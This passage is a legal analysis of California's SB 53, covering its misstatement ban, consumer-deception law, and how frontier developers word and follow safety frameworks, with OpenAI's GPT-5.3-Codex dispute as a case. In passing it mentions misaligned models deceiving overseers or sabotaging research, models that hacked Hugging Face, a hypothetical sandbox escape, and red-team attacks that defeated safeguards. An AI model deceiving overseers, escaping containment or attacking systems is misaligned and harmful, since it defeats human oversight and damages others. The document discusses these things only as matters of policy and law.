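SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances." The ban had no such exception when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill on July 16, 2025, and it did not yet mention compliance with a company's own framework. FastDemocracy lists further amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5. In its second analysis, on September 11, the committee included the exception among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had come back because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

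Under the July wording, a company that tested carefully and reported its results honestly could still have broken the law if the results turned out to be wrong. The exception protects that company, but only if it acted both reasonably and in good faith. The exception does not cover a manager who sincerely repeats an unchecked rumor about a test, because that is not reasonable, or one who cites a respectable-looking test report while knowing that the test was faulty, because that is not good faith.

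SB 53 does not specify who must prove that the exception applies. California courts usually place that burden on the party relying on an exception, so a company should expect to show what it knew on the day it published the statement and why it believed the statement was true.

In an online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, participants argued that the ban gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and that silence in interviews and posts is probably safer. The exception weakens this argument by protecting honest, reasoned warnings, but a company that says nothing still has no statement to defend. However, the law requires large developers to address catastrophic risk in the framework and the transparency report.

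So far, companies have continued to warn about AI risks. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). This is weak evidence about SB 53's effect, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and securities law gave it a separate reason to disclose risks. Candor can also be used against companies in court. The four nonprofits that brought the complaint quote AI executives' warnings as evidence that their companies know the technology is dangerous.

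### Facts, half-truths, opinions and old statements

The simplest misstatement is a false fact, such as claiming to have run a test that the company did not run. Vague praise is usually safe. Lawyers call it puffery, a boast too general for a reasonable person to rely on, and "our most responsible model yet" is probably an example. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns that technical terms can turn a boast into a claim that a court can check.

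Pao and colleagues' main example is *Shamoon v. GM*, an investors' lawsuit over Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company. Cruise executives had described its cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy." The court rejected the challenge to the first phrase because reasonable investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. It allowed the challenge to the second because an engineering standard defines Level 4. Similarly, a court could check "the model is below the High threshold in our framework" against the framework and the test results, but would have little to test in "we take biological risk seriously." Pao and colleagues also advise companies to check their statements to investors for words such as "all," "every" and "fully." The advice also applies to system cards, since a single exception makes a sentence with such a word false.

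A half-truth misleads by leaving something out. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, without mentioning the dragging. When investors sued, the court compared that account with the regulatory record and found that the two differed enough for the investors to pursue their claims.

A developer does not have to publish everything it knows. Saying nothing about a test is not a misstatement, although it may breach the separate duty to summarize risk assessments and their results. If the developer does describe the test, it has to include whatever readers need to avoid a wrong impression. Marking a redaction is safer than deleting text silently, because readers can see that something is missing.

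Safety documents also contain many opinions, such as "we believe the remaining risk is low." An opinion is plainly deceptive if the company does not hold it, and it can also mislead if the company holds it for no good reason. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. Readers would assume that the company had done some work before reaching that view, and they would assume the same of an AI developer that calls a risk low. Under SB 53, a sincere opinion with no basis would probably fail the exception's requirement that the statement be reasonable.

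Other statements are true when made but become false later. A safeguard that worked in March may fail in June because someone discovers a new attack. The exception probably protects the March statement, because it depends on whether the company spoke reasonably at the time. If the company repeats the claim in a June blog post, it makes a new statement, which is judged by what the company knows in June. SB 53 contains no general duty to correct an old transparency report, and it is unclear whether leaving one online counts as making the statement again. A company that learns its report is wrong would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty, especially since publishing a dated correction takes little effort.

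### The general laws against deception

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as well as misleading advertising. Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) quotes a description of the law as protecting consumers from "new, creative, and cutting-edge forms of unlawful, unfair, and misleading behavior." A statement is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the company believed it, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove fraud in the usual sense. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI relies partly on the UCL.

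The state's False Advertising Law is narrower. It applies only to statements a business makes to sell something, and only if the business knew, or would have known with reasonable care, that they were untrue or misleading. The UCL incorporates the False Advertising Law, and plaintiffs often use a violation of one to support a claim under the other, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Government lawyers can enforce both laws without showing that anyone believed the statement or lost anything. Since California voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court added that a plaintiff who sues over deception must have relied on the deceptive statement.

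Other states have similar statutes. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of violating Florida's trade practices law. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI falsely assured users that its product was safe. The test in Florida, as in New York, is whether the statement would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. Illinois also requires that the business intended people to rely on the statement, but not that it knew the statement was false.

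Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their decisions. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. MLex also mentions an earlier case over false claims about an AI system's ability to detect weapons, and says the California attorney general's remit is broader than the commission's because it includes nonprofits.

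| Law | Intent to deceive | Reliance | Harm | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not required, but good-faith and reasonable statements are exempt | Not required | Not required | Attorney general, for penalties |
| UCL | Not required | Only for private plaintiffs | Only for private plaintiffs | Attorney general, some local prosecutors, people who lost money or property |
| False Advertising Law | Not required, but the business must have known or had reason to know | Only for private plaintiffs | Only for private plaintiffs | Same as UCL |
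| Florida and New York consumer statutes | Not required | Not required | Only for private plaintiffs seeking damages | State officials, injured people |
| Illinois consumer statute | Only an intent that people rely on the statement | Only for private plaintiffs | Only for private plaintiffs | State officials, injured people |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Not required | Not required | Not required for deception | Federal Trade Commission |

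### When a company's account of itself is commercial speech

The general deception laws can be this strict because they regulate commercial speech. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, but it gives much more protection to mistaken statements in public debate. A developer facing a UCL claim might therefore argue that its safety documents are part of a debate about technology, not advertising.

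Nike tried a similar argument. In the 1990s journalists and labor groups reported abuses at Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike answered with press releases and with letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the factories paid at least the legal minimum wage and protected workers from physical abuse. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under the UCL and the False Advertising Law, alleging that these claims were false. Two lower courts held that the First Amendment protected Nike's statements.

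In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three, holding that Nike's statements could be commercial speech even though Nike made them during a public controversy and outside conventional advertising. The court considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the message. Nike was in business, it was addressing people who bought its products or might influence those who did, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. The court noted that Nike could readily check what happened in its factories.

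The dissenters thought it unfair that Nike risked liability for any error in its reply while the First Amendment fully protected its critics' mistakes. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the issue. Nike settled that year, paying $1.5 million to a labor monitoring group, so no court decided whether its statements were false. Kasky had not claimed any personal loss, and since Proposition 64 a plaintiff who claims none cannot bring such a case.

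A system card resembles Nike's letters in most respects. A business writes it about its own product, customers read it, and the company can best check its claims about testing. The developer's best reply is that SB 53 requires it to publish the report for public safety, not to promote sales. That reply is much weaker if salespeople send the card to customers or the company quotes it in marketing. An executive's essay on whether AI will eventually escape human control is different because it contains predictions on a public question and few facts about the company's operations. One document can contain both kinds of speech, and a court would probably consider each challenged sentence separately.

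SB 53's own ban covers more than commercial speech, so it could reach the executive's essay if the essay discusses risks from the company's models. That would raise a harder constitutional question, because in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. SB 53's good-faith exception gives it a better chance of surviving a challenge because it protects honest and reasonable mistakes.

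### Five sentences from a system card

Suppose that by March 2027 Alder, the hypothetical company whose revenue and computing power were close to the thresholds, has become a large frontier developer. It releases a model with a system card, which its sales staff also send to business customers. The results below assume that each error is material.

| Sentence | What happened | SB 53 | UCL | False Advertising Law | FTC Act and other states' statutes |
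|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Independent biologists tested the model before release." | The biologists canceled, and the writer relied on an old schedule | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| "The model refused 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks." | It refused 99 percent of single requests but only 61 percent in longer conversations | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |
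| "We believe the model poses no catastrophic risk." | Executives believed this, but staff had not finished the main test | Probable violation | Probable violation | Probable violation | Probable violation |
| "Our safeguards stop every known method of attack." | This was true in March, but a researcher published a successful attack in April | None in March; unclear afterward | Probable violation from April | Probable violation once Alder should have known | Probable violation from April |
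| "In testing, the model never escaped its sandbox." | Careful checks missed a software fault that hid two escapes | No violation | Probable violation | No violation | Probable violation |

Whoever wrote the sentence about biologists made an honest mistake that one telephone call would have exposed. Alder therefore acted in good faith but not reasonably, so SB 53's exception does not protect it. Alder also fails the False Advertising Law's standard of reasonable care. It would struggle to argue that the error was immaterial, because SB 53 specifically requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

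The refusal rate is accurate for the requests it covers, but it misleads because customers will assume it describes ordinary use, in which people hold long conversations. Alder had the 61 percent figure when it published the card, so it would struggle to show good faith. It could have made the sentence lawful by giving both results.

The third sentence is probably unlawful even with the words "We believe", because readers would expect Alder to have finished the main test before giving an opinion on catastrophic risk. But a court might treat so broad a sentence as a prediction, particularly if the rest of the card explained that testing was continuing. A more careful version would state which tests Alder had completed, the results, and which tests remained.

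The sentence about known attacks can become false over time because it says "every." Alder had good grounds for it in March, but if its sales staff are still sending out the card in May, customers will receive a false claim, which the consumer laws are meant to prevent. Under SB 53, Alder could argue that it made the statement only once, in March, but each new email to a customer looks like a new statement. Adding "as of March 1, 2027" would solve much of the problem, as long as Alder did not use the date to hide an attack it already knew about.

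The laws differ most over Alder's false claim about the sandbox, the isolated computer system in which it tested the model. Alder used a sound method, checked its equipment and reported what it saw. SB 53 excuses the error, and so does the False Advertising Law, because reasonable care would not have revealed it. The UCL and the FTC Act have no such defense. However, an enforcer is less likely to sue over an honest error that the company corrects quickly, and a judge could consider Alder's care when deciding on a remedy.

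Alder might argue that SB 53's exception should protect it under the UCL too. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that conduct the Legislature has specifically permitted cannot violate the UCL. But the court distinguished permitting conduct from merely not prohibiting it. SB 53's exception states only that the act's own ban "does not apply" to honest and reasonable statements, which seems to fall short of permitting them.

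### Whether a breach of SB 53 also violates the UCL

The UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices lets plaintiffs base claims on violations of other laws. A business that breaks a labor or environmental statute, for example, may also face a UCL claim. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the courts have not settled whether anyone can enforce the act through the UCL instead.

Plaintiffs have a good textual argument that they can base a UCL claim on a violation of the act. Section 22757.15 reserves "a civil penalty described in this section" to the attorney general but does not mention injunctions or the return of customers' money, which the UCL offers. Under section 5(c), the act does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking statute even though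 Congress had repealed their right to sue under that statute directly.

The Legislature can also block such claims expressly. California's consumer privacy law, for example, states that violations of it cannot be the basis for a private lawsuit under another law. SB 53 has no comparable sentence. It also lacks the milder wording of *Ca. Bus. and Prof. Code § 22589.2*, which says that its chapter creates no private right to sue but does not affect existing rights. That chapter covers another set of duties that only the attorney general enforces.

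Developers can answer that the Legislature chose a single enforcer for a technical and sensitive law. If the UCL applied, district attorneys across the state could each sue and seek separate penalties. California courts have likewise barred private plaintiffs from using the UCL simply to enforce the state's Unfair Insurance Practices Act, which the Legislature left to the insurance commissioner. But in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a customer to sue an insurer under the UCL for false advertising, because that claim did not depend on the insurance act.

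The attorney general seems to have the strongest case for using both laws, since the Legislature gave that office the power to enforce SB 53. Private plaintiffs have a plausible but less certain case, and they would still have to show that they lost money or property. A customer who bought a subscription after reading a false safety claim might meet that requirement. An advocacy group might also meet it, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) that an organization can do so by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. The four nonprofits' suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies could test how far that rule extends to AI.

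Whether a UCL claim can rest on a breach of SB 53 has little practical effect for most misstatements, because a plaintiff can call the statement deceptive under the UCL without mentioning SB 53. It matters more for violations that deceive nobody, such as reporting a critical safety incident on the twentieth day instead of the fifteenth, because a UCL claim would then have to rest on the breach itself. It matters most to a frontier developer with $200 million in revenue. SB 53 sets no fine for a company of that size, so the UCL may be the state's only way to seek a penalty for its late report.

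## Writing a safety framework the company can follow

Subdivision (a) of California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published safety framework, and subdivision (e) bans misleading statements. The exception for honest and reasonable mistakes covers only statements under subdivision (e), so a developer that wrote its framework sincerely can still break the law by later failing to follow it.

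### Why a broken commitment is a separate violation

Alder, the hypothetical company that becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, commits in its framework to repeating its cyberattack tests on every released model each quarter. It has hired enough engineers to do so. In May two of them resign, and Alder skips the second-quarter tests on three models. The commitment was honest when Alder published it, so it was not a misstatement, but Alder has failed to comply with its framework. If Alder then writes in a July transparency report that it has followed the framework throughout, it also makes a false statement about compliance.

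Section 22757.15 lists failure to follow the framework separately from false statements. The penalty depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation, but the act has no rule for counting violations. A court could treat the three missed tests as one violation or as three, so the most Alder could owe is either $2 million or $4 million, including the penalty for the false statement. The compliance duty also has no materiality requirement. A test that runs two days late is a breach, though a judge would have little reason to impose a large penalty for it.

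Before publishing a safety framework, the company should check that each sentence is true. It should also have the staff who will carry out each commitment confirm that they can do so every time, even when people leave or a release date moves up.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 depended on one line in a table. That month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, "High" and the more severe "Critical."

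For models at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment," which means extensive use inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and might deceive its overseers or sabotage research. In a neighboring column explaining the risks, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its technical controls could undermine its other safety work "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. However, the requirement does not include long-range autonomy as a condition.

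The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, read the requirement as written. Under that reading, the model needed the misalignment safeguards because OpenAI had treated it as High, and the group saw no sign of them. OpenAI read the two columns together. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called the wording "ambiguous" and said the company had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no evidence that this model had such autonomy. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity after the fact, would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on these risks, so its defense depended heavily on its reading of the clause.

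The framework's text seems to favor the Midas Project's reading. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI already suggested a misalignment report for highly autonomous models with High capability in any tracked area, so the cybersecurity requirement adds little on OpenAI's reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, also fits the Midas Project's reading, because it described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers such safeguards. OpenAI's better argument is that the requirement's purpose limits its scope, since the danger described in the cybersecurity row assumes long-range autonomy and a safeguard makes little sense where that danger is absent.

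But OpenAI had trouble showing that the danger was absent. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to assume that the model lacks autonomy, although working for a long time doesn't prove that it can plan and complete an attack alone.

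OpenAI's framework also allows it to argue, in a report on misalignment safeguards, that the model cannot act autonomously. Making that argument in a report would have been safer than treating the lack of autonomy as a reason not to need the safeguards.

It is unclear how a court would choose between two readings of a framework. California courts can interpret an uncertain contract against the party that wrote it, and the Federal Trade Commission holds advertisers responsible for a false meaning that reasonable consumers could take from an ambiguous claim. But a framework is neither a contract nor an advertisement, and a judge might hesitate to penalize a company for following a plausible reading of its own text.

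### How clearer wording would have settled it

Either meaning would have fit in a sentence or two. To express its own, OpenAI could have written:

> If a model that we treat as High in cybersecurity completes at least half of our eight-hour autonomy tasks, we will apply the misalignment safeguards before more than 100 employees use it. If we cannot measure this reliably, we will assume that the model meets this threshold.

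The stricter meaning is simpler:

> We will apply the misalignment safeguards to any model that we treat as High in cybersecurity, whatever its level of autonomy, before more than 100 employees use it.

The figures are only illustrations, but both versions replace "large-scale" with something staff can count. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without definite evidence that it reached that level, so a lawyer could argue that the requirement never applied. The words "treat as" in both versions prevent that argument. The first version also needs its last sentence, because without it a company could avoid the safeguards by lacking a good test.

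OpenAI knew about the ambiguity before the release, since the system card describes it. It could have changed the framework first, but instead it promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions. OpenAI had nothing to amend if the note in the system card only explained what the framework already meant, but if the note changed the requirement, publishing it there was probably not enough, because SB 53 requires the company to publish the modified framework itself.

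### What happened afterward

No court has decided who was right. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*). The attack came from different models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, but it shows how quickly a new model can meet a condition that an earlier one was excused for not meeting. That month OpenAI also said its existing evaluations had missed unwanted behavior in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods.

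In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's safeguards for internal deployment.

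The California Attorney General sued OpenAI that month, accusing it of failing to follow its internal policies. But the complaint's first page cites the UCL and the public nuisance law, not SB 53, and the introduction concerns the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, so the February question remains open.

### What other developers have written

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document for legal compliance and another that they call voluntary or describe as going beyond the law. The compliance documents are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic released shortly before SB 53 took effect. The broader ones are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares them with policies from Google and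 xAI. It draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, so it presents the critics' side.

| Document | How the company identifies a dangerous model | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High and Critical capability levels, assessed by tests and judgment | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards |
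| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Three tiers for most risks, assessed by tests and judgment | No release while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Capability tiers for each risk | An "approach to mitigations"; nothing binding at each tier, according to Gallagher |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Risk reports, with provision for outside review | Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development |
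| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | New evaluations for such updates |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A score above 50 percent on a test of how often a model lies | No release above that score |

### Firm commitments or described practices

OpenAI firmly promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level. Its compliance framework is less strict about consulting outside experts, from whom it "may solicit and obtain input." OpenAI could probably release a model without consulting any and still comply with that provision.

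If a commitment is firm, staff know what to do, the company can use a dated record to prove it complied, and customers and officials have something to check. But methods change quickly, which is a reason to describe practices in general terms. A company that promises to run a particular test may have to keep running it even when every model scores 100 percent, or else amend its framework.

A company must follow the practices its framework describes in the present tense, even without the word "will." OpenAI wrote in its compliance framework that covered models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment, so releasing one without those evaluations would be a failure to comply.

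A company can most safely commit to steps it controls, such as running a test or holding a review. Promises about results are much riskier. When testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the safeguards OpenAI planned for GPT-5.3-Codex, they found six methods that defeated it on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about 10 hours. A company that had promised to block all dangerous requests would have violated its framework on the day of release. It could have complied if it had instead promised to test its safeguards and review the findings.

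### Numerical or judged thresholds

xAI's limit was easy to check. A week after publishing the framework, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Under the act, that explanation would help only if the framework itself limited the threshold to other kinds of models.

A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just under the limit. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance could move the score by about three points either way, so the model's true rate could have been as high as 52 percent. A company that uses a numerical threshold should specify the version of the test, the number of questions and what happens when a result is within the margin of error. Otherwise staff may be tempted to repeat the test until the model passes.

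A company that relies on judgment can consider evidence that a single score misses. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." It treated strong results on its three cybersecurity tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests lacked active defenders and other features of real networks. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company using this approach has followed its framework. In July, experts argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had reached the Critical level. One part of the definition of Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels," and even Johnston, who thought the models qualified, accepted that the phrase could be disputed.

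Anthropic found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but the pressure shows a weakness in attaching severe consequences to a company's judgment about itself.

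A test score is often a sensible trigger for a review, with the final decision left to the reviewers' judgment. Under the Preparedness Framework, a test score at a preset level indicates that a model may have crossed a threshold, and a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then considers the evidence. A company that adopts this method should require reviewers to give written reasons whenever they decide that a high score does not mean the model has crossed the threshold.

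### Exceptions and defined terms

SB 53 gives executives no power to excuse the company from its framework. If the framework requires four weeks of outside testing and the chief executive approves a release after three, the release is still a violation. Writing an exception into the framework can prevent this, because staff who use the exception properly are still following the framework.

Alder might let its head of safety postpone a test for up to 14 days when equipment fails, provided the general counsel agrees in writing and the company mentions the delay in its next transparency report. It should not allow tests to be postponed to meet a release date. An exception "where business needs require" would cover almost anything, and the state could argue that a framework containing it does not describe how the company manages risk.

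A company could reasonably give the final decision to senior executives, who can weigh the whole business and answer to the board, or to safety staff, who have less reason to favor a release. OpenAI gives it to the company's leadership, which can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

When these rules apply depends on the framework's definitions. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When Gallagher asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the update ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety tests. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on a new model, which Google announced a week later, but that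 is an inference. If the framework had defined "material increase," for example as a rise of 10 points on any listed test, the identity of the underlying model would have mattered less.

A framework's definitions also have to match the statute. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk of 300 deaths in one cyberattack falls below that threshold but well within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's compliance framework uses the lower figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

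### When a rival releases first

A competitor's reckless release does not suspend a company's duties under SB 53. If the company wants to lower its safeguards in response, its framework must already allow that, or the company must amend the framework first.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has such a clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical capability model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

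The argument for such a clause is that a company's restraint may achieve little once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere, but critics can object that it lets every company blame another for weaker safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this problem, because two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But if a third developer released a model with almost no safeguards, both could lower theirs nearly to that level.

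The clause is also hard to use lawfully. OpenAI would need reliable evidence about a competitor's private safeguards, and its public explanation would be a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A general counsel should decide in advance what evidence would be enough.

### One framework or two documents

*California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, advises developers to compile their policies into one framework and comply with it rigorously. A single document is easier for staff to follow, and readers do not have to work out which promises the state can enforce.

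OpenAI and Anthropic chose to keep their voluntary safety policies separate from the frameworks the law requires. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. OpenAI (2026) likewise called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Separation lets a company experiment without risking a penalty each time a new practice fails. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, about one every five weeks. If that policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification for every material change.

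The drawback is that the strongest promises may end up outside the statute. OpenAI describes the top cybersecurity tier in its compliance framework in almost the same words as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, but only the Preparedness Framework contains the promise to halt development. This difference became important on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level.

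Anthropic's choice is harder to reconcile with its support for the law. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said developers would have to be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties," and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of existing practice. It later said the law would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon such commitments. Its own best-known commitment, to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, was in the voluntary policy. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping that commitment, which it did publicly in February 2026.

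A short compliance document may also fall short of New York's stricter requirement for detail.

### Whether the voluntary document creates liability

A company can still be liable for a policy it calls voluntary, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements and general consumer laws apply to it. The Federal Trade Commission has treated false privacy promises as deception since its 1998 case against GeoCities, a web-hosting company, even though no law required GeoCities to make those promises. The attorney general's suit against OpenAI applies similar reasoning to safety. It cites OpenAI's alleged breach of its internal policies to argue that the company's public assurances were misleading.

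What the state must prove depends on where the promise appears. If Alder's legal framework promises four weeks of outside testing and Alder allows three, the shortfall itself is the violation. If the promise appears only in a voluntary policy, the state has to show that Alder misled people. The state would probably fail if Alder changed the policy before the release, but it would have a much better case if the old promise stayed on the website while customers bought the model.

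The state could also argue that a voluntary policy is part of the legal framework. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, whatever the document is called, and many voluntary policies fit that description. The company would answer that the act requires only one framework and lets the company choose which document that is, but no court has settled the point.

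Cross-references weaken the company's answer. OpenAI wrote in its compliance framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices," and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of its deployment governance. Anthropic has said it addresses state requirements through public documents "including" its compliance framework, which leaves open whether others count. A company that wants a clear boundary should state which document is its SB 53 framework and list, with dates, any outside passages that form part of it.

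### Changing the framework

If the required yearly review finds nothing to change, the company does not have to write a new version, but it should keep a dated record of the review. Only a material change starts the 30-day deadline for publishing the new text and a justification. Steptoe advises companies to set up a procedure for revisions in advance.

OpenAI's procedure names the executives and groups that may propose changes, including the general counsel and the Safety Advisory Group. Its legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to two boards or their committees for oversight, and the company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

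SB 53 does not define a material change. Correcting a spelling mistake is not one, and raising a danger threshold almost certainly is. A sensible test for a "clarification" is whether it would change what the company has to do for any current or planned model. By that test, OpenAI's explanation of the autonomy condition would be a material change if the original clause had no such condition.

Suppose Alder decides on March 10, 2027 to cut outside testing from four weeks to two. It has until April 9 to publish the change. But if it releases a model on March 20 after two weeks of testing, while the old framework is still on its website, the state can argue that it still applied. Alder should publish the new version before anyone relies on it. The change would not excuse an earlier breach.

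The act allows a company to weaken its framework, but the justification has to be honest. If Alder writes that two weeks of testing is as effective as four, but its records show that testers found 12 of the last 40 serious flaws in the third and fourth weeks, that statement is probably misleading. Alder would be safer admitting that it wants to release models faster and explaining how it will make up for the lost testing.

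### Whether liability rewards vague promises

Critics say this system punishes the companies that promise the most. Gallagher argues that Anthropic, the company with the strongest policy in the industry, responded to a binding law by writing a thinner document for it, and that other companies will do the same. Johnston described SB 53's minimum requirement as little more than adopting a plan of the company's choice and being honest about it.

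The two-document approach is good evidence for this criticism, because companies kept detailed commitments but put them where the compliance duty may not apply. It is less clear that liability led companies to weaken the commitments themselves. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, cited competitors who were "blazing ahead" to explain why the company dropped its pause commitment. Vague frameworks also came before the law. xAI's first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and the April 2025 commentary on OpenAI's framework said the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

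Gallagher notes that a $1 million penalty is trivial for a company worth $730 billion, as OpenAI was. A fine that small gives companies little reason to keep their promises or to avoid making them. They may worry more about a public finding that they broke their own safety rules, or about other lawsuits that use the same facts.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. Anthropic similarly argues for light requirements that can adapt as practices improve. California lawmakers accepted that disclosure would not be enough by itself, writing in findings reprinted by AGORA that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care."

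Vague wording can also hurt the company. OpenAI's unclear clause gave it a defense, but also led to a public accusation within days of a major release. A firm commitment is less risky than it seems, because a company can change it by publishing the new version and its reasons. This argument is stronger for commitments about ordinary tests than for a promise to stop development, which a company is most likely to regret just when it matters.

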